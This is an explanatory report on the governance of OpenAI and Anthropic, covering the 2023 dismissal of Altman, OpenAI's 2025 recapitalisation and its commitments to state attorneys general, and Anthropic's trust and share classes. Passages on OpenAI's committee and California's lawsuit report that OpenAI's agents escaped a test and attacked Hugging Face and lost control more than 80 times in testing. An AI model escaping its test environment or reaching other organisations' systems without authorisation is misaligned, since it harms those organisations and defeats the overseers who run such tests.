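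On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to take up that offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 700 of the 770 employees soon signed it, and the count eventually reached 745. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He explained at the trial that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. He also had money at stake, though he testified that losing his equity did not worry him that weekend. He estimated in May 2026 that his shares were worth about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

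In their letter, employees accused the board of telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had said something like this, but more bluntly. Her remark had a basis in the charter, in which OpenAI promised to benefit humanity and anticipated that it might give way to a safer rival, though it sounded reckless to people whose jobs were at risk. Sutskever accepted that destroying the company might serve the mission in extreme circumstances, but he did not think the circumstances in November 2023 were that extreme.

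Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

Documents from the trial show that Nadella, two other Microsoft executives and Altman discussed candidates for that board in a text thread. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, as GeekWire reported from an unredacted copy. Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in Altman's return. Both may be right, because Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's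 entire workforce, which gave it leverage without having to make demands.

### How far was safety the reason?

Many early accounts attributed the dismissal to a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive who wanted to move quickly. Some reports linked it to Q*, a secret research project on mathematical reasoning. Toner and Sutskever gave other reasons under oath. Soon after his appointment, Shear denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. Murati said her own concerns were about management.

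Some of the accusations concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman once falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

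Safety therefore seems to have mattered mainly because the directors could not oversee it without accurate information. A chief executive who can misreport a lawyer's opinion on a safety review can also misreport a risk estimate. But there is no good evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to delay a particular model. The dismissal tested whether a nonprofit board could replace a chief executive it did not trust. A board might meet less resistance if it ordered two months of tests and kept its chief executive.

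The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors.

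This conclusion does not fully clear Altman, because a board can have good reason to dismiss an executive even when his conduct does not require it. The review was also hard for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI released no written report and the participants disagree about whether the new directors received a full oral briefing. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm, but he could not judge the investigation.

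### What the board could not command

The board had the formal power to replace its chief executive, but it could not make anybody work for the replacements. Altman lost his job as soon as the directors voted, no investor could veto the decision, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and the directors had no other supplier ready. Microsoft also had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could probably have continued much of their work.

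The board also had no money to offer the staff. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's lawyers, meanwhile, set up a subsidiary within 24 hours to employ the departing staff, at an estimated cost of nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, put Nadella's offer at up to $29 billion. Either sum is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

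The board probably lost the staff over the first weekend mainly because it did not explain its decision. Employees knew that Altman had built a successful company and that four directors, three of them outsiders, had called him less than candid. California Insider reported that Nadella was also unconvinced and suspected "jealousy" or a misunderstanding. The directors may have felt unable to say more because the memo's best evidence came from Murati, the interim chief executive, and publishing it would have exposed her as a source against her predecessor.

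Murati was also a poor choice of successor because she did not support the board's decision. She shared many of its criticisms of Altman but still wanted him back. She testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that their handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos".

### Could another board have won?

On one reading, the structure failed. Fortune (2023) took this view at the time: "Looks like the money won". The outcome supports it, because the directors used their strongest power and lost to people whose interests that power was supposed to override. Investors and staff held stakes that gained value as the company grew, and nothing obliged either group to accept the board's decision. One company supplied both the money and the computing. All of this followed from how OpenAI had chosen to raise money since 2019. It gave employees shares even though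 its charter had already warned about conflicts of interest among them.

A second view is that the structure was sound and four people misused it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", a surprising misjudgement by a co-founder who worked with them every day. The directors interviewed few if any of the witnesses named in the memo, surprised their main funder and left the staff to guess at their reasons. They could have done each of these things differently under the same bylaws.

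The directors had a reason to act quickly and secretly. Dismissing Altman required all four of their votes, so he could have kept his job by persuading just one of them, and he was persuasive. Sutskever switched sides within three days. A longer inquiry, or a warning to Microsoft, would have given Altman time to organise before the vote. After the vote, he organised quickly from his home, with help from a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb. Better preparation would have strengthened the board's case, but it would also have increased the risk that Altman would prevent the dismissal.

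It may also be that no board could have prevailed once the staff could leave together. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $2 million (an invented figure) at the price of the pending sale. If she resigns alone, she may miss the sale and has to find another job. But if nearly everybody moves to Microsoft, her shares will be worth very little if she stays, and she may receive something close to their original value if she moves. Once she expects the others to go, she should go too, whatever she thinks of Altman. Signing a letter is less risky than resigning, so even an employee with doubts had good reason to sign. The 745 signatures are therefore strong evidence that the staff wanted the company to survive, but much weaker evidence that they thought Altman was honest.

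Toner's testimony supports this view. California Insider reported her saying that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" because the directors had to reconsider how to serve the mission. They could previously think of OpenAI's collapse as a setback for a dangerous technology, but after the offer a collapse would have moved the same researchers to a company with no nonprofit above it. Murati feared that other staff would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and she tried to keep employees together by rallying them around Microsoft and Salesforce. OpenAI could hardly have prevented such moves by contract, because California law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

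By Monday the board had almost certainly lost, but it is much less clear that this was unavoidable. The staff's loyalty to Altman was strong but not blind, and several of the executives closest to him had serious complaints. If Murati had agreed in advance to take the job and defend the decision, and if the directors had published two or three documented examples on Friday, some employees would probably have waited for the facts, which would have weakened the threat to leave together. The directors' mishandling of the dismissal best explains how they lost the staff, and they could not then hold out because employees could easily leave.

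The structure contributed to both. It gave control to a board that could lose a third of its members in a year without replacing them. It required no inquiry, no succession plan and no agreement with Microsoft about what would happen if the directors used their power. It prevented investors from dismissing the board, but did not protect the board against employees who no longer accepted its authority.

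## What does OpenAI's structure since 2025 require, and who can enforce it?

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit could still legally fire him. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with no more say than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money without the change. A $40 billion funding round depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025, according to a Reuters story relayed in TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*.

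Former employees, leaders of charities and Elon Musk all objected, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most power to stop the plan. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and each state's attorney general supervises charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two months after a group led by Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Bonta's office said Musk had not shown that the suit would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own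 purposes.

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. That month it also answered a petition from its critics in a letter to Bonta, saying it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). The two officials kept pressing the company. In September, after deaths that relatives or officials linked to ChatGPT, they wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). They let the revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025.

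The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, now called OpenAI Group. At the recapitalisation, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%, while staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The recapitalisation removed the caps on investors' returns and the nonprofit's right to everything above them. In exchange, the Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's stake implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the business, so a tenfold rise would mean about $5 trillion.

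The Foundation, which is meant to protect the mission, therefore has a large stake in OpenAI's growth. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Its directors plan to spend the money on curing diseases and on protection against AI risks, so they could reasonably worry about a fall in the share price. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, warns that the warrant could bias decisions about releases towards speed.

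### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI made its promises in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. Under clause 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them, through a special class of stock called Class N. Clause 7 lists steps the company cannot take without the Foundation's written consent, such as changing its mission, selling its main assets or creating other shares that vote on directors. But clause 2 also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation would then lose these powers.

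Investors have less power over the company's directors. Not For Private Gain reports that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but investors cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then chooses the replacements. Based on the October 2025 shareholdings, if each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

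Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary company law. On safety and security, it requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In the example of the two-month delay, the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion cost against the risk, but OpenAI Group's board may not count the stockholders' loss. Directors could still justify releasing the model without the delay under the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They could argue that a delay would keep a useful product from people, or that the lost revenue would leave a less careful rival in the lead.

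The memorandum also leaves "safety and security issues" largely undefined. The term clearly covers testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law or the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews major releases, belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Under clause 11 it can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. This power is useful because the company's staff write the thresholds and measure the models against them. The committee could order the two months of tests without proving that they would cut the risk by 0.1 points rather than 0.01. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had described a similar power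 to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The memorandum mainly made that power harder to withdraw, because OpenAI must now give the state advance notice of any material change to it.

The committee's authority before a model is ready for release is harder to judge. Clause 9 promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and requires OpenAI to set out that right in a contract between the Foundation and the company. The clause also relies on a board resolution from September 2024. OpenAI has published neither document, though it must give the contract to the attorney general.

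Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by early September 2026, with the first due in late October. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material weakening of its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. This clause gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court to stop the change, probably within those three weeks.

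### Can the Foundation supervise its own directors?

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Clause 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets him attend board meetings and receive the same information as the company's directors. Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit board, and Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The clause refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025 and so exclude Christiano. Delaware's version omits that word, and the *Report Card* counts the condition as met.

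Kolter and Christiano can raise objections but need other directors' support to win a vote. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, they would need at least four votes from the other nine directors to remove a director of OpenAI Group, and all nine also sit on the Group's board. The Safety and Security Committee may have the same imbalance. By October 2025 OpenAI had named four members, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and only the chair was required to stay off the company's board. Robert Bartlett of Stanford told Route Fifty that he expected a "pretty active role" for the committee, but he called its eventual membership and the overlap between the boards a big question.

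A director on both boards owes loyalty to the mission in one role and must balance it against stockholders' interests in the other, except on safety and security. The memorandum's remedy is to train directors on these duties every year, with help from the company's chief compliance officer. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy from OpenAI, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, runs a company that partners with it. Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group but lets that board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement.

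The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It is advocacy from people who think it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and some of its charges are weaker than they sound. For example, it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, but clause 3 ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, itself a critic, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The count of directors is a much stronger point because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

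Taylor called safety "our highest priority" in 2025. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is a fair description of where the safety researchers work, but it leaves out the Foundation's duty to supervise them, which was the main thing the two states had negotiated to keep.

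A reasonable argument for sharing directors is that people who attend the company's meetings are harder to mislead. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that it could not get accurate information. But Kolter's right to attend without a vote weakens this argument, because OpenAI could give other outside directors the same right.

Excessive deference seems a likelier failure at OpenAI than another confrontation like the one in 2023, because most of the people who would have to start a confrontation now help to run the company. The law would certainly allow one, and OpenAI's investors still have no termination clause. Fried and Reiter, who worry more about guardians who do too much, think the restructuring has done little to reduce the risk of another confrontation.

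### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He added that the company had not resisted.

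Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he did not say in the quoted passages which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The committee was formed in May 2024, so both requests may predate the new structure. The company would have little reason to resist a week's delay to an unimportant model, but far more to resist two months of tests that cost $3 billion. No published document shows that the committee has ever ordered anything comparable to such tests.

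The committee may also lack the staff to challenge the company's estimates. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation oversees OpenAI Group full time. Yet clause 13 requires the company to provide the personnel and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides, so the board could already demand a team of researchers.

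The power to halt releases would not have helped much in the gravest known case, because the danger arose during testing, before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then gave the committee oversight of the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. The unpublished contract probably determines whether the committee could have stopped the tests.

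### Who can enforce the promises?

If the Foundation fails to restrain the company, someone outside has to act. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so a person harmed by an OpenAI model has no claim under it. Stockholders can sue, but most have little reason to object if a board gives too much weight to profit.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's board | Appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors; refuse changes to the mission | Nine of its 11 members sit on the board they supervise |
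| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Part-time members and no known staff |
| Other stockholders | Remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in a year; sue over the balance of interests | They gain from growth, and the Foundation picks any new directors |
| California's attorney general | Sue under the memorandum, charity law or general business law | Needs information that OpenAI holds |
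| Delaware's attorney general | Act in court for the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Also relies on OpenAI for information |

Courts can enforce OpenAI's procedural duties far more easily than the requirement that directors consider only the mission when they approve a model. A judge can check whether the company has appointed a second outside director, published its report or given 21 days' notice. To show that directors considered something other than the mission, a state would need evidence such as an email in which they discussed the share price, and well-advised directors seldom put that in writing.

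The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a successful suit would most likely end in an order to comply. Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalisation also depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If it did not, he could try to reopen the whole deal, but a court would probably hesitate to undo the ownership changes at a company that had since taken in new investors.

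The memorandum has no end date, but the two parties can end it by written agreement. Enforcement therefore depends partly on who holds the elected office of California Attorney General. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". A successor who cared more about keeping OpenAI in California could meet its managers every quarter without ever suing.

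Under a law known as SB 53, California can also fine large AI developers that break their own published safety plans. In February 2026, a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing such laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What Musk v. Altman left undecided

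Musk, a founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued to enforce its original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jury found that any harm to Musk came before those dates.

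The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so OpenAI won without a ruling that its conduct was lawful. The court did not decide whether Musk had donated without conditions, as OpenAI argued, or whether building a for-profit business had broken a promise to donors. It also did not rule on Musk's requests to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

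Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has filed. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal, but in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

The outcome shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a mission that weakens gradually. OpenAI began letting investors earn capped returns in 2019 and did not remove the caps until 2025. A donor may have no harm to prove at the first step and may be too late to sue once the change is unmistakable.

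### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

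Bonta brings two claims, neither for breach of the memorandum. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He bases it on misleading statements about safety and on the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second is for public nuisance, conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

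Bonta may have chosen these grounds because they are easier to prove. To show a breach of clause 8, the state would have to establish what directors had in mind, whereas it can show that a statement was misleading by comparing what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring with what its engineers did. He gave up nothing by choosing them, since the memorandum expressly preserves the state's other rights.

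He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer instead. Either way, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would do more for safety than a fine.

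OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

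Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Under clause 18 of the memorandum, the state was supposed to receive timely information about OpenAI's operations. If Bonta is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not provide enough of it.

### What a share flotation could change

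OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It has not set a date. Brockman said in the autumn that the company would be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, quotes him as saying it would list "when we feel is the right time for us". Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from private investors at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion.

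Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's consent to create new shares that carry votes on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions. But selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26% to 20%, investors would need about 83% of the votes not held by the Foundation, instead of 90%.

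Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment powers and the committee's contract will remain in force if the company goes public. The prospectus would have to explain who controls the company and might reveal how much authority the contract gives the committee over testing.

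## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and shareholders?

At OpenAI, most of the people who protect the mission also sit on the board they supervise. Anthropic's founders gave the job of protecting the mission to the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust, who work outside the company, have no financial stake in it and influence it by choosing some of its directors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He meant to reassure them, but if the trust cannot remove a chief executive, it may also be unable to stop one. Since Anthropic went public, the trustees probably need the support of one director, whom they cannot appoint or dismiss alone, to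 overrule the founders when the founders are united.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust. Its purpose matches the one in the company's charter, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation structure.

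The trust gets its power from Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The plan called for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

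The trustees never had authority over management. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even once it had all its seats, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors whom the trust elects can vote to dismiss the chief executive, but they need enough votes on the board to succeed.

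Anthropic also gave shareholders a way to overrule the trustees. A large enough supermajority could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. The company could enforce the trust's rules against the trustees, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, but members of the public could not, although the trust exists largely for their benefit.

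*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) pointed out that outsiders could not judge how much protection this gave, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or shown that the trustees could do anything that shareholders disliked. That protection depends heavily on the size of the supermajority. If shareholders need 90% of the votes to end the trust, a small group of loyal founders can protect it, but if they need 60%, a handful of large investors might have enough.

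### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust was slow to use the power it did have. By December 2023 it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, but it did not choose its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. It also lost two trustees, leaving three of the planned five. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he runs. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the United States government's AI Safety Institute, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

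In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now in the majority. Jay Kreps left the board the following month. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust had elected a majority as promised and answered "Kinda". He counted three trust appointees among the remaining six directors and was unsure which directors Anthropic had included in its earlier count.

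Anthropic had until September 2027 to keep that promise, so the delay did not break it. But for most of the trust's first three years, the other directors could have outvoted its appointees if the trustees had wanted a confrontation.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders own a small share of the company compared with other technology founders. Dario Amodei held about 2% before the IPO, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, he and his co-founders would have lost control of ordinary shareholder votes to investors.

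The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus did nothing about this. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts and finds that the first had no founders' share at all and left control with the trust. The founders' share appeared in a later draft. The version that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 had five classes of stock, which thezvi and NDTV Profit describe as follows:

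| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Google, Amazon, other business partners and a public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside Class T | No |
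| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also cites as a precedent the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the directors through a separate class of stock. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family has a financial stake in its company.

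Class F consists of one share, which keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic sells, so the other shareholders can never outvote it in a general vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, that should happen only if somebody abstains or has left.

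Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or commit serious misconduct that counts as "cause". Class F has no fixed end date. It begins to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### Who controls the seventh seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. NPR reported that the trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. By that count, the trustees could outvote the founders. But the Associated Press, in a story on Boston 25 News, reported that the trust chooses only three directors and the other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

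The two accounts are compatible. The prospectus states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four, so the seventh seat must be a Class T seat. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. NPR is therefore right about who puts the four directors forward, while AP's count is the number the trustees can choose freely.

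Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This gives a founder a say over the one director who can break a tie between the trust's appointees and the founders'. The exemption would matter little at most companies with a dominant owner, because that owner can choose the directors anyway.

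### A dispute over two months of tests

Suppose the trustees want the two months of extra tests from the earlier example, and all seven founders want to release the model now. The trustees cannot order the tests themselves. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told AP that the trustees "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers. They need the board to tell Dario Amodei to wait, or to replace him if he refuses, and that takes four of the board's seven votes.

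Without the seventh director, the trustees can count on at most three votes. Even those are uncertain, because the directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not the trust, and may think the tests unnecessary. The trustees could then replace a director who disagreed. Delaware law lets shareholders act in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If Anthropic's charter allows this for Class T, the trustees could finish the formalities in a day. Recruiting someone who understands the tests and is willing to join the board during a dispute would take longer. The trust needed more than two years to put together its first majority.

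The founders cannot stop the trust from replacing any of these three directors, because Class F does not vote on them. But the founders control the three seats filled by shareholders other than the trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei were to occupy two of them, according to The Straits Times, and the founders' 50.1% lets them choose who gets the third. If that director sided with the trustees, the founders could elect somebody else by the next annual meeting.

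The vote is then three against three, and the seventh director decides whether to delay the model's release for the tests. The founders cannot dismiss her by themselves if she votes for the delay. If she votes for release, the trustees can dismiss her only with the nominating committee's consent, which the founders would presumably block.

An empty seventh seat would suit the founders almost as well as a friendly director. A tied board cannot give Amodei a new instruction, so if he already has authority to release the model, he can go ahead. The nominating committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting the trust's nominees, without having to find a candidate who agreed with the founders. The board had the same three-to-three split after Jay Kreps left in May 2026, though there is no sign that anyone used it this way.

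If Anthropic instead needed the board's approval for every major release, a tie would hold the model back, and the three directors elected by the trust could secure the tests without a fourth vote. This rule would give the trustees more power in this dispute than the formal right to elect a majority, even though it would not let them dismiss anyone.

The trustees can also make a dispute public. A listed American company must report a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company, describe the disagreement. Investors and regulators would therefore learn of a resignation in protest, or the sudden replacement of a reluctant director, well before the end of the two months. Gadinis thinks the openness that comes with a listing could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. He may be right, but only if the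 trustees are willing to cause a fall in the share price that costs the staff billions of dollars.

Even if the trustees won the vote, they might not keep the company together. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed with Israel's assurance and told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of the events at OpenAI. If the board dismissed Amodei against the wishes of six co-founders, the staff might refuse to work for his replacement, as happened at OpenAI.

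### How the founders could end the trust

If the founders lost the board vote, they could try to end the trust. Before Anthropic went public, that required a supermajority of shareholders under the 2023 design. According to NPR, it now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

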